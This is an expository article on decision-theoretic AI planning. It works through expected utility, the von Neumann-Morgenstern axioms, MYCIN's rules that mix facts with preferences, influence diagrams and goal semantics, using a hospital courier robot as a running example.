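# Representing Preferences in Decision-Theoretic AI Planning

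## What a planning agent believes and what it prefers

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing actions in advance to bring about a result somebody wants. In the simplest kind, the program knows exactly what each action will do and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. In most real settings, an action's effects are uncertain. A delivery robot can slip, and a treatment can fail. Decision-theoretic planning handles such cases by giving each possible outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for how much somebody wants it. The planner then picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The probabilities express beliefs and the utilities express preferences, and much of designing such a planner is keeping the two separate.

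In *Agents, Decisions, Beliefs, Preferences, Science and Politics* (2006), the computer scientist David Poole writes that what an agent should do depends on its capabilities, beliefs and preferences. Its capabilities are what it can do and how much it can compute, it forms its beliefs from observation and memory, and its preferences are what it considers important. Poole claims that this list is complete, so two agents alike in all three should do the same thing. Goals fall under preferences, but an agent that cannot be certain of reaching its goal also needs to know what trade-offs it would accept.

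Leibniz hoped in 1685 that people in a dispute could one day calculate who was right. Poole thinks he was partly right. If two people disagree about what is true, they can find where their views predict different things and check. If they share the same preferences and observations and disagree only about what to do, a computer should be able to work out the answer. But if they disagree about what they want, neither calculation nor observation will settle it.

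That last claim applies only to preferences that are independent of beliefs, and many everyday preferences depend partly on beliefs. A nurse who prefers the short corridor because she thinks it is safe may change her mind when she reads the accident log. Calculation can also show that a person's preferences contradict one another, though it cannot show which of them to give up. Poole also treats questions of right and wrong as matters of preference, which anyone who believes in moral facts will reject. Planning requires only the narrower claim that measurements of a corridor do not determine how much a delay matters.

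### A courier with two routes

Suppose a hospital robot carries a blood sample from a ward to the laboratory. There are three possible outcomes: the sample arrives on time, it arrives late, or the robot loses it. An outcome describes everything about the result that somebody cares about, so three would not be enough if the staff also cared about noise in the corridors. The robot sometimes falls on the short route, so the sample arrives on time with probability 0.85 and is lost with probability 0.15. The long route is safe, but the sample always arrives late. Arriving on time has utility 1, losing the sample has utility 0, and arriving late has some utility L between 0 and 1.

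| Route | Robot would stay upright in the short corridor (probability 0.85) | Robot would fall there (probability 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | on time: 1 | lost: 0 |
| Long | late: L | late: L |

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

This gives 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85 for the short route and L for the long route. A ward that sends urgent samples might have L = 0.6, so its robot should take the short route, while a ward that sends routine samples might have L = 0.9, so its robot should take the long one. The wards can differ in this way even if they have the same robot, floor plan and accident log, and neither is mistaken about the corridor.

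A change in belief can also change the choice. If L stays at 0.6 but the chance of a fall rises to 0.5, the short route is worth only 0.5, so the robot takes the long one. Someone who sees only that the robot took the long route therefore cannot tell whether the staff expect a fall or do not much mind a delay.

Finding L means asking someone, and it matters whom one asks. In their textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) describe a diagnostic program that a company sells to a doctor. Its advice could reflect the values of society, the company, the doctor, the patient or whoever is paying, and these may differ a great deal.

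A richer version of the same problem appears in *One-Off Decisions*, a section of that textbook. A delivery robot chooses between a short and a long way and also decides whether to wear pads, which make an accident less severe but add weight. One table holds the beliefs: the chance of an accident is 0.2 on the short way and 0.01 on the long way. The pads do not appear in it, because they have no effect on whether the robot falls. A second table holds a utility for each of the eight combinations of pads, route and accident, from 100 for a quick unpadded trip without mishap down to 0 for an unpadded accident on the long way. Putting the two together gives four expected utilities:

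| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Pads, short way | 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83 |
| Pads, long way | 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 75 = 74.55 |
| No pads, short way | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 100 = 80.6 |
| No pads, long way | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.2 |

The best plan is to take the short way with pads. If the owner is in less of a hurry and raises the utility of a slow, safe, unpadded trip from 80 to 85, the expected utility of the slow, unpadded plan becomes 84.15. It is now the best plan, even though the probabilities haven't changed.

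### Why one number per outcome can be enough

It is not obvious that a single number can represent an agent's preferences, since delay and damage look like different kinds of thing. Money is the natural common measure, but the average amount of money does not always match what people prefer. Poole and Mackworth point out that most people would rather have a sure million dollars than a coin toss between two million and nothing, though both average a million dollars.

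The standard justification comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, started from choices between gambles and derived the numbers from those choices. A gamble in this sense, or lottery, is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The short route is the lottery [0.85: on time, 0.15: lost], and the long route is the lottery that yields "late" with certainty. A preference is a ranking of such lotteries. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents, the ranking has to meet four conditions, or axioms:

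- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person ranks one above the other or finds them equally good. "I can't compare them" is not an available answer.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if "late" ranks between "on time" and "lost", then some lottery between "on time" and "lost" is exactly as good as "late".
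- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order. If the staff prefer the short route, they should still prefer it on learning that, whichever way the robot goes, there is a 10% chance that the laboratory has closed.

The theorem is that a person's preferences meet these four conditions if and only if utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The mathematics is secure, and Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, carried out the proof in Lean 4, a program that checks each logical step.

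The proof assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and its utility is the probability of the best outcome in that lottery. So L = 0.6 means that the staff are indifferent between a sample that is certainly late and a gamble with a 60% chance of "on time" and a 40% chance of "lost". By independence, replacing every outcome in a more complicated lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change how good the lottery is. Multiplying out the probabilities then leaves a single chance of the best outcome, which equals the lottery's expected utility. For the ward with L = 0.6, the long route is as good as a 0.6 chance of arriving on time, and the short route offers a 0.85 chance.

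Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject an axiom, and people have found reasons to reject most of them. Transitivity has the best-known defence. Someone who strictly prefers A to C, yet finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay to get A back. She ends up with A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat.

Completeness is harder to defend, because a forced choice need not express a judgement. Poole and Mackworth defend it by arguing that an agent must act, and that in acting it ranks its options whether it means to or not. Von Neumann and Morgenstern granted that a person may be unable to say which of two things she prefers. They noted that dropping completeness gives a utility with several dimensions, which they found more complicated and less satisfactory. Completeness is probably the axiom to worry about most for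 a courier robot, because staff who have never thought about the question may have no settled L, and the robot still has to go one way or the other.

Continuity seems wrong to people who say they would accept no chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

People's choices can violate the independence axiom, as in an experiment that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In one version with a hundred tickets, people first choose between a sure $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Then they choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many take the sure money the first time and the $2,500 gamble the second. No utility function fits both choices because,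 if the utility of nothing is 0, the first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) and the second requires the reverse.

Poole and Mackworth accept that people systematically depart from expected utility theory and that other models predict their choices better. They still use expected utility for artificial agents, arguing that a good description of human choice need not be a good design for a machine, but add that a machine that deals with people should allow for how people reason. This seems a reasonable working position, though it does not answer the philosophical objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) names four challenges to the theory as an account of all rational preference: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

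### What the numbers mean

The axioms determine utilities only up to a choice of scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding any constant changes no decision. If the courier's utilities 1, L and 0 become 5, 4L + 1 and 1, the short route is worth 4.4. The long route is worth 3.4 when L is 0.6 and 4.6 when L is 0.9, so each ward's robot takes the same route as before. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to temperature as thermometers measured it before physics had found an absolute zero.

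A utility of 0 therefore doesn't make a lost sample worthless in any absolute sense, and it is meaningless to call one outcome twice as good as another. Ratios between utility differences are meaningful because they stay the same under any change of scale. With L = 0.9, the step from "late" to "lost" is nine times the step from "on time" to "late"; with L = 0.6, it is one and a half times.

A utility function must do more than put the outcomes in the right order. If L = 0.9, squaring the ward's utilities gives 1, 0.81 and 0. "On time" still beats "late" and "late" still beats "lost", but the long route is now worth 0.81 and the short route 0.85, so the robot takes the short one. A designer who asks only for a ranking of outcomes, then fills in numbers that look about right, has made up the part of the preference that determines the route.

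Utilities do not measure pleasure, and they cannot be compared between people. If a nurse and a laboratory technician both have L = 0.6, a delay may still bother one more than the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate." The theory requires a person's preferences to be consistent but does not otherwise limit them, so someone who ranked "lost" above "on time" could satisfy every axiom.

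So far the probability of 0.15 has been taken as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probability as long-run frequency, which suits a robot with a long accident record, but for a new robot somebody has to judge the chance of a fall. Leonard Savage addressed that case in 1954, in a theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out in detail. The theory starts with states of the world, which the agent does not control and may be unsure about; outcomes, which matter to the agent; and acts, each of which pairs every state with an outcome, as each row of the courier's table does. From preferences among acts that satisfy his axioms, Savage derived a single set of probabilities for the states and a utility function for the outcomes. The agent has beliefs about states and desires about outcomes. The derivation requires these beliefs and desires to be independent: an outcome must be equally desirable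 whichever state it occurs in, and the size of a prize must not affect which event the person thinks more likely.

### What a knowledge base holds

Many AI programs keep their beliefs in a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules from which the program draws conclusions. Brachman and Levesque's *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2005) describes it as a set of sentences that the system believes to be true. *Propositional Definite Clauses*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, uses a simple format in which a fact is a bare statement and a rule has the form "this, if that and that". The courier's knowledge base might contain the fact that the corridor is wet and the rule that the corridor is slippery if it is wet, from which the program concludes that the corridor is slippery. If a sensor then finds the corridor dry, the fact was false and the program should remove it.

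A programmer can type in "late is bad" just as easily, but no sensor reading could show it to be true or false, and the two wards do not disagree about any state of the building. Brachman and Levesque contrast "John knows that..." with "John fears that...", which can introduce the same content but express different attitudes toward it. A plain knowledge base can express only one attitude. Entering "the sample is late" makes the program treat the sample as late, and the same entry cannot also record that lateness is something to avoid.

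A preference could be stored as the content of a belief, but that belief alone would not determine where the robot should go. "The head nurse prefers samples on time" is true or false, evidence bears on it, and it can sit in the knowledge base beside the belief that the corridor is wet. Some other part of the program must still adopt her ranking as the one to act on. "Late is bad" also omits the quantity needed for the decision. It holds for both the ward with L = 0.6 and the ward with L = 0.9, yet the robot should take a different route for each. *Prototypical Applications*, an earlier section of the textbook, lists a delivery robot's goals and the preferences that fix its trade-offs as a separate input from its prior knowledge, such as a map, and its past experience.

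## How AI moved preferences out of its knowledge bases

Many AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s did not store preferences separately from facts. They stored advice as rules, and one rule could combine a fact about the world with a judgement about what mattered. AI researchers had already tried decision theory and mostly given it up.

### The early Bayesian programs

The first programs for medical diagnosis used Bayes's theorem, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) traces them to work by Ledley and Lusted in 1959 and by Gorry and Barnett in 1968. Such a program started with the probability of each disease before any examination and the probability of each symptom given each disease. When a doctor entered a patient's symptoms, it calculated the new probability of each disease.

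A diagnosis needs only probabilities, but deciding whether to order another test also requires a measure of how bad a mistake would be. At least one early program already kept these preferences in a separate table from its beliefs, with an entry for each way of mistaking one condition for another. It weighed the cost of a further test against the expected benefit of making fewer mistakes.

The number of probabilities was a serious problem. A complete model of 10 diseases and 20 symptoms, each either present or absent, needs 2³⁰ − 1 probabilities, just over a billion, because a patient can have any combination of them. Programmers therefore assumed that each patient had exactly one disease and that, given the disease, the symptoms occurred independently. These assumptions reduced the model to 10 × 20 + 9 = 209 probabilities. Critics called the method "Idiot's Bayes", but it could work well.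 In the 1970s a program by de Dombal and his colleagues diagnosed acute abdominal pain correctly more than 90% of the time, while expert physicians averaged between 65% and 80%.

Enthusiasm faded in the early 1970s anyway. Henrion and colleagues suggest that poor user interfaces were one reason, since developers had paid little attention to how doctors worked. Critics also found the two assumptions too restrictive and thought the full theory hopelessly intractable. They doubted that a table of probabilities could capture what an expert knows, or that users would trust conclusions they could not follow. Most of these complaints concern probabilities, but researchers who abandoned decision theory because of them also gave up its utilities.

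### The turn to logic and rules

In planning, the main alternative was logic. Haddawy and Rendell's review of the relation between planning and decision theory describes a method that Cordell Green published in 1969. The program received logical descriptions of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, then tried to prove that a situation meeting the goal existed. The proof yielded a sequence of actions leading to that situation. The method was very inefficient because the program needed many axioms about what each action leaves unchanged.

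STRIPS, a robot planner from 1971, described actions more compactly. For each action, it listed the facts that must be true beforehand, the facts the action makes false and the facts it makes true. It assumed that everything else stayed the same. The goal in these planners was a crude kind of preference, a condition that a plan either meets or fails. But a goal alone gives a planner no way to compare a slow, safe plan with a quick, risky one.

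In medicine and other expert fields, researchers turned to production rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". An expert could state knowledge one rule at a time, and a programmer could apparently add or remove a rule without changing the others. Henrion and colleagues think the appeal of this approach may have been the decisive blow to the early Bayesian programs. They add that many researchers who adopted it had little exposure to or interest in decision theory.

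### Preferences among the facts in MYCIN

Stanford researchers developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on diagnosing and treating bacterial infections. The original version had 200 rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500. Each conclusion carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly the evidence counted against or for it. *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter condensed from Shortliffe's 1976 book on the program, gives an example in which the conclusion is a belief that a laboratory can check. If an organism has a certain stain and shape and grows in air, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to a particular family of bacteria.

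MYCIN stored its rules about treatment in the same format. RULE145, for example, applies when the patient has meningitis and the drug under consideration is cephalothin, clindamycin, erythromycin, lincomycin or vancomycin. It concludes that it is "definite (1)" that the drug is not a potential therapy. The rule doesn't include a reason. The reason may be purely factual, for instance that these drugs do not reach the infection in sufficient quantity, or somebody may have judged their benefits too small for their risks. A reader cannot tell which from the rule, because the conclusion would be marked "definite" in both cases.

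Another rule, RULE060, recommends five drugs against Bacteroides bacteria and gives each a number, from 0.99 for clindamycin down to 0.27 for carbenicillin. Even if the numbers measure only how often each drug works, a recommendation also depends on side effects and how much they matter, neither of which has a separate entry in the rule.

William Clancey came across the problem while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Students need to know why a rule is correct, but MYCIN's rules did not include the reasons. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives the example "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule does not mention that the drug deposits in developing bones and can blacken a child's permanent teeth.

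Those two facts alone do not justify the rule. Somebody must also judge that blackened teeth are bad enough to outweigh any advantage tetracycline has over other drugs for the child. This judgement is easy to miss because nearly everyone would rather avoid blackened teeth. But if a child has a dangerous infection and the other drugs are unlikely to work, a doctor might reasonably prescribe tetracycline despite knowing nothing new about its effect on teeth.

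Clancey also found preferences in the certainty factors. MYCIN's causal rules connect a condition to something that might have caused it. One of these rules covers patients with bacterial meningitis who take corticosteroids, when there is only circumstantial evidence of the cause. Steroids weaken the immune system, which makes the patient more vulnerable to bacteria that normally live in the body, so the rule gives *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.4 and another organism 0.2. According to Clancey, the factors in causal rules generally mixed judgements of probability with judgements of cost and benefit, rather than expressing probability alone. They partly reflected how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing a treatment.

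Suppose that a mild infection has a 40% chance of being present and a deadly one has a 10% chance. An expert who wants doctors to treat the deadly infection might give it a certainty factor of 0.5. The advice may be good, but nobody can recover the 10% from the 0.5. If a study then finds that the deadly infection is half as common as the expert thought, its probability should fall to 5%, but nobody can tell how far to lower the certainty factor because the expert didn't record how much of it was probability.

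The meaning of certainty factors was unclear for other reasons too. Henrion and colleagues explain that MYCIN's designers originally intended them to measure a change in belief, not the resulting probability. Yet MYCIN used them in place of relative probabilities when it suggested treatments. In effect, it treated all infections as equally common beforehand, although diseases often differ in frequency by many orders of magnitude. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a closing chapter of the book on the MYCIN experiments, acknowledges a related weakness in putting all knowledge into rules and tables, which failed to separate causal links from heuristics.

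### Utilities in a symbolic planner

While MYCIN was gaining rules, Jerome Feldman and Robert Sproull (1977) proposed adding utilities to logic-based planners. Their paper, *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, uses a standard puzzle in which a hungry monkey cannot reach bananas hanging from the ceiling. The monkey can walk to a box, push it under the bananas, climb up and eat. A symbolic planner finds this sequence from lists of facts and actions. If the room has four boxes, the planner finds four plans that all meet the goal.

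Feldman and Sproull gave eating a utility of 200 and gave each step a cost: 1 for each unit of distance walked, 20 for climbing and 5 for eating, plus a cost for pushing the box. The planner could now add up the numbers and choose the best box. They then supposed that some boxes were cardboard and would collapse. If a box is wooden with probability p, the expected utility of using it is

EU = −(walking + pushing + climbing) + p × (200 − 5) + (1 − p) × (utility of giving up)

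The monkey has to walk, push and climb in either case, but it eats only if the box holds its weight. If giving up has utility 0, a box that is 10 percentage points more likely to be wooden is worth 19.5 more, so the monkey should walk up to 19.5 units further to reach it. Feldman and Sproull pointed out that the AI problem solvers of the time could not express this trade-off between effort and reliability.

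A purely symbolic program could also represent preferences, for example with a statement that being fed after a long walk is better than being hungry after a short one. Feldman and Sproull thought that this led to crude and awkward models. A program that compares plans by such rules needs one for every combination of goals and circumstances, and adding a new option may mean rewriting many of them. A utility function keeps the information about trade-offs in one place, where it is easy to change. Sproull (1977), in *Strategy Construction using a Synthesis of Heuristic and Decision Theoretic Methods*, also used a model of the traveller's utility to guide the search of a program that prepared travel itineraries.

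They argued for using symbolic reasoning to rule out senseless plans, such as reaching for bananas from across the room, and expected utility to choose among the rest. They conceded that the numbers this required could be hard to obtain, and they did not claim that every program needed utilities. A theorem prover may have no reason to prefer one proof to another, and sometimes planning uses more resources than a better plan would save.

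### The revival and the value node

Interest in decision theory returned in the second half of the 1980s. *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) attributes this to a clearer view of what older AI techniques could not do and to new, computationally tractable ways of representing decisions.

One weakness of rules was that they treated uncertain beliefs as more modular than they are. Suppose a man is sneezing, which could mean a cold or an allergy. If a cat walks in, an allergy becomes more likely and a cold less likely, although cats have no effect on colds. A rule from "sneezing" to "cold" misses this unless someone writes an exception. In a belief network, a diagram whose arrows connect related uncertain quantities, the same inference follows from the probabilities.

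Belief networks also partly answered the old complaint about a billion numbers, because each quantity needs probabilities only for the combinations of values that the quantities pointing to it can take. MUNIN, a network for diagnosing disorders of nerves and muscles, had about 1,000 uncertain quantities, and a program could use it to make a diagnosis in under five seconds. But the critics of the 1970s were partly right. Gregory Cooper showed that exact calculation in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, so a method that is fast for every network is unlikely to exist.

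Belief networks contain no preferences. Influence diagrams, which the decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson had described by 1981, add them. Henrion and colleagues distinguish four kinds of node:

- A decision node, drawn as a rectangle, for a choice between actions.
- A chance node, drawn as a circle, for something uncertain.
- A deterministic node, drawn as a double circle, for something that follows with certainty from the nodes pointing to it.
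- A value node, drawn as a diamond, for how much the decision maker wants each result.

Their example is a patient deciding whether to have heart surgery. The chance nodes include the state of the arteries, a possible heart attack and the years of life remaining. Arrows run to the value node from length of life, quality of life and cost, so a reader can see what the recommendation takes into account. An arrow into a decision node instead means that the person will know that fact before choosing. *From knowledge bases to decision models* uses the same types of node to model an engineer's choice between replacing a possibly faulty aircraft part and trying to repair it while it is still on the plane.

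For the hospital courier, the route is a decision node and "the robot would fall in the short corridor" is a chance node. Together they determine the outcome of the delivery, so both point to a deterministic node for it. That node points to the value node, which holds the utilities 1, L and 0. A technician changes only L when the robot moves to another ward, and only the probability of a fall when the corridor gets a better floor.

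Keeping probabilities and utilities separate also lets a designer check how far each could change before the advice changed. The short route has expected utility 1 − p, where p is the chance of losing the sample, so it is better than the long route, with expected utility L, whenever p is less than 1 − L. A doctor can similarly ask how likely heart disease must be before surgery is worthwhile, and how many years of life the patient would give up to be free of pain.

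The value node makes it easier to keep preferences separate, but it doesn't force anyone to. An expert who fears a disease can still enter too high a probability for it, as may have happened with MYCIN's certainty factors. The programmer can also leave out something the patient cares about. Henrion and colleagues think deciding what the utility should cover is generally the most important stage in modelling preferences. They are surely right that explicit preferences are better than what they found in rule-based programs, where a model of preferences was "only implicit or absent". An explicit utility can still be wrong, but a doctor who disagrees with it can see which number to dispute.

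### What planning kept from logic

During the 1990s, many planning researchers adopted the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP represents preferences as rewards, numbers that the planner adds up over time, and keeps them separate from the probabilities of moving between states. Blythe (1999) described a resurgence of work on planning under uncertainty and credited it to faster computers and better algorithms for probabilistic inference. He thought practical decision-theoretic planners were still some way off.

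AI kept using logic after it adopted probability and utility. A planner still has to represent what its actions do, and logic is often a compact way to do that. A robot that tracks 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states, too many for a programmer to list, but a rule about one action can cover millions of them at once. Many planners that use MDPs therefore still describe states by the facts that hold in them, much as STRIPS did.

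*A Decision-Theoretic Abductive Basis for Planning* (Poole and Kanazawa, 1994) combines the two approaches directly. It describes the world with definite clauses, the "this, if that and that" rules of the courier's knowledge base. The clauses draw conclusions from assumptions. The agent controls some of these assumptions, and only the others have probabilities. For example, the courier controls "the robot takes the short route" but not "the robot slips", which has a probability of 0.15. An ordinary logical clause then states that the sample is lost if the robot takes the short route and slips, and the utility is attached to the lost sample.

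Rules also proved useful for building decision models. Henrion and colleagues describe RACHEL, a program by Samuel Holtzman that advised on infertility. Its rules built an influence diagram for each patient that included the patient's preferences. John Breese's program ALTERID assembled diagrams from a knowledge base of facts about variables and their probabilities. Researchers therefore kept using logic and rules after decision theory returned, but they no longer had to encode preferences as if they were facts.

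### How to separate the two in an existing rule

Plenty of programs still contain rules like MYCIN's, and a designer who inherits one can repair it in three steps:

1. Look for entries on which two people with the same evidence could disagree. Words such as "recommend", "avoid" and "should" are a good place to start.
2. Split each of these entries into the possible outcomes, the probability of each outcome under each action, and a utility for each outcome.
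3. Recompute the best action and compare it with the old rule. Repeat this whenever a probability or a utility changes.

To find a preference in step 1, the designer should ask whether two people could still disagree about the entry if they agreed on the probability of every outcome. Two engineers can read the same accident log and disagree about the chance of a fall on a new floor because they began with different expectations, but that is a disagreement about beliefs. The designer also can't rely on whether anybody actually disagrees. A rule that everyone on a ward accepts may still express a preference, because they may all happen to want the same thing.

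Suppose that the courier's knowledge base contains the rule "take the short route". A programmer wrote it for a ward with L = 0.75, when the chance of losing the sample on that route was 0.15. Two wards could agree on the 0.15 and still want different routes, so the rule contains a preference. Splitting it gives the probability of loss, p, and the utilities 1, 0.75 and 0. The designer can now see what happens as the risk rises:

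| Chance of loss on the short route | Expected utility, short | Expected utility, long | Best route | Stored rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.75 | short | short |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | either | short |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | long | short |

The stored rule is right at a risk of 0.15 but wrong at 0.30. The program will still apply it at 0.30, because the rule contains neither the risk nor the utilities and so doesn't change when they do.

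A programmer might instead replace the rule with "take the short route if the chance of loss is below 0.25". This gives the right answer for this ward at every level of risk. But 0.25 is 1 − L, so a ward with L = 0.9 needs a limit of 0.10, and someone who finds 0.25 in the code could easily mistake it for a safety standard or a measurement. The program can store the limit to save time if it also keeps L and recalculates the limit when L changes. Feldman and Sproull suggested storing ready-made rules for similar reasons. One of their example rules chooses the monkey's strategy from two distances and holds every other quantity fixed. They recommended checking the range of values over which such a rule remains valid.

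The same procedure works on a medical rule. *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics* (Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan, 1986) uses decision theory to evaluate a rule from MYCIN, with a computer tool to calculate and plot the results. It suggests that combining decision theory with heuristic rules would help expert systems justify their decisions.

The tetracycline rule makes a good exercise, here with invented numbers. Suppose tetracycline cures a child's infection with probability 0.9 and blackens the teeth with probability 0.3, while another drug cures it with probability 0.8 and leaves the teeth alone. Let a cure with normal teeth have utility 1, no cure have utility 0 whatever happens to the teeth, and a cure with blackened teeth have utility s. If the cure and the blackening are independent, the expected utility of tetracycline is

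EU(tetracycline) = 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3s) = 0.63 + 0.27s

The other drug has an expected utility of 0.8. A parent with s = 0.5 gets 0.765 for tetracycline and should choose the other drug, as the rule recommends. A parent with s = 0.9 gets 0.873 and should choose tetracycline. The two parents should choose differently even though they agree on every medical fact. If the infection becomes resistant and the other drug works only 60% of the time, tetracycline is better for both of them, and even for a parent with s = 0.

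Hospitals also use rules to remind doctors of things they may have overlooked. Wagner, Overhage and colleagues, in *Representing CARE rules in a decision theoretic formalism*, rebuilt rules of this kind so that the program could represent the probability that a reminder is a false alarm and the relative utilities of true and false alarms. In the simplest case, a reminder is worth sending if

P(true alarm) × benefit > P(false alarm) × cost

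If only one reminder in five is correct, reminders are worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct one is more than four times the harm of a false one. Two clinics with the same patients could set that ratio differently. Wagner and colleagues also dropped an earlier assumption that reminders are independent of one another. They intended the model as a step towards testing whether this approach outperforms rules, so the paper does not settle that question.

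Splitting a rule shows which utilities are missing, but the rule itself gives little information about their values. If "take the short route" was correct when the risk was 0.15, we can infer only that L was at most 0.85. Asking the rule's author may not help much either. Clancey reports that physicians very often cannot explain why the rules they follow are correct, and that when they do give reasons, they do so slowly and tentatively.

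## Choosing what the preferences are about: goals, outcomes and histories

After separating preferences from facts, a designer has to decide what the preferences should rank. A goal only sorts results into successes and failures. A ranking of final outcomes compares the situations plans can end in. A ranking of histories also covers what happens along the way, so it can distinguish a blood sample that stayed cool throughout from one that warmed up and cooled again.

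Most planning research of the 1990s used goals. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, surveyed three AI planning conferences and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and defined success clearly. In 55 of them, any plan that reached the goal was as good as any other. Goals are popular because they make planning easier. A planner that has to get a sample to the laboratory can work backwards, looking for an action with that effect, then for actions that make it possible. A planner that has only a procedure for comparing two complete results must build whole plans and compare them, with no guidance on how to improve a bad one.

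### What a yes-or-no goal leaves out

Suppose the designer of the hospital courier replaces its utilities with a goal and has the robot maximise the probability of achieving it. If the goal is "the sample arrives on time", the robot takes the short route, which succeeds with probability 0.85, because the long route never succeeds. If the goal is "the sample arrives", the robot takes the long route, which is certain to succeed. Neither goal lets the designer choose L, the utility of a late sample. In effect, "on time" sets L to 0 and "arrives" sets it to 1, whereas L was 0.6 for one ward and 0.9 for the other.

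The designer could give each ward whichever goal produces the right route, but this works only while the risk stays the same. If the chance of a fall rises to 0.5, the ward with L = 0.6 should switch to the long route, but a robot with the goal "on time" will keep taking the short one. Haddawy and Hanks give the general result that maximising the probability of a goal always agrees with maximising expected utility only if utility has just two values, one for every success and a lower one for every failure.

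A goal gives no basis for choosing between plans when none of them can achieve it. If building work closes the short corridor, every plan has a zero chance of delivering the sample on time, so the robot has no reason to prefer delivering it late to leaving it on the ward.

Adding more goals makes the ranking of outcomes only slightly finer. *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) examines goals in an absolute sense, where any outcome that meets the goal is at least as good as any that fails it. Suppose the staff have two such goals, that the sample arrives on time and that it stays cool. The first goal makes a prompt, warm sample at least as good as a late, cool one, and the second makes the reverse true, so the two must be equally good, whatever the staff think. With any number of independent goals, outcomes can only be graded by whether they meet all, some or none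 of them, so meeting nine goals out of ten is no better than meeting one.

### Goals as preferences with everything else equal

*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) gives goals a weaker meaning that avoids this problem. For the hungry monkey, the goal of having bananas means that having them is at least as good as not having them, other things being equal (a ceteris paribus preference). The monkey need not prefer every outcome with bananas to every outcome without them. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are and whether it slipped on a peel, and some are worse than going without.

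To make the definition exact, the designer describes each outcome by its attributes, the respects in which outcomes can differ. One attribute records whether a condition γ holds, and the rest cover everything else that matters. Then γ is a goal if, for every setting b of the other attributes,

(γ, b) ≽ (¬γ, b)

whenever both combinations are possible. The symbol ≽ means "is at least as good as", and ¬γ means that γ does not hold. If γ is better in at least one of these comparisons, it is a strict goal. The definition covers only what makes a goal desirable. In most planners a goal is also a commitment to act, which Wellman and Doyle leave aside.

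"The sample arrives on time" is a goal for both wards in this sense. The goal no longer requires a prompt, warm sample to be as good as a late, cool one, so the staff can rank those two as they like. But goals alone now settle very few choices. They rank one outcome above another only if the first meets every goal the second meets and the two are alike in everything the goals don't cover. When goals conflict, the planner also needs information about how much each one matters.

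### The raincoat example

Whether something is a goal can also depend on how the designer describes the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle imagine a person who would rather stay out of the rain. She prefers to wear a raincoat if she is in the rain and not to wear one otherwise.

The obvious description has one attribute for "wearing a raincoat" and another for "out in the rain". If we hold the rain fixed, wearing the coat is better than not wearing it in the rain, and worse otherwise. So neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal.

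Now replace "out in the rain" with two odder attributes, which still tell all four outcomes apart:

| Outcome | Wearing a raincoat | Wearing one and out of the rain | Not wearing one and out of the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rain with a coat | yes | no | no |
| In the rain without a coat | no | no | no |
| Out of the rain with a coat | yes | yes | no |
| Out of the rain without a coat | no | no | yes |

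To test whether wearing a raincoat is a goal, we need two outcomes that differ in the "wearing a raincoat" column and agree in the other two. Only the two outcomes in the rain qualify. The person prefers the one with the raincoat, so wearing a raincoat is now a goal, even though the person's preferences haven't changed. If the extra attributes were instead "wearing one in the rain" and "not wearing one in the rain", we could compare only the two outcomes out of the rain, and *not* wearing a raincoat would be a goal.

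This happens because the odd attributes cannot vary freely. Nobody can wear a raincoat while "not wearing one and out of the rain" is true, so we never make the comparison that would count against wearing the coat. Wellman and Doyle prove that if every combination of attribute values is possible and a condition is a goal, it remains a goal under any other description. A designer should therefore test proposed goals on attributes that can vary freely.

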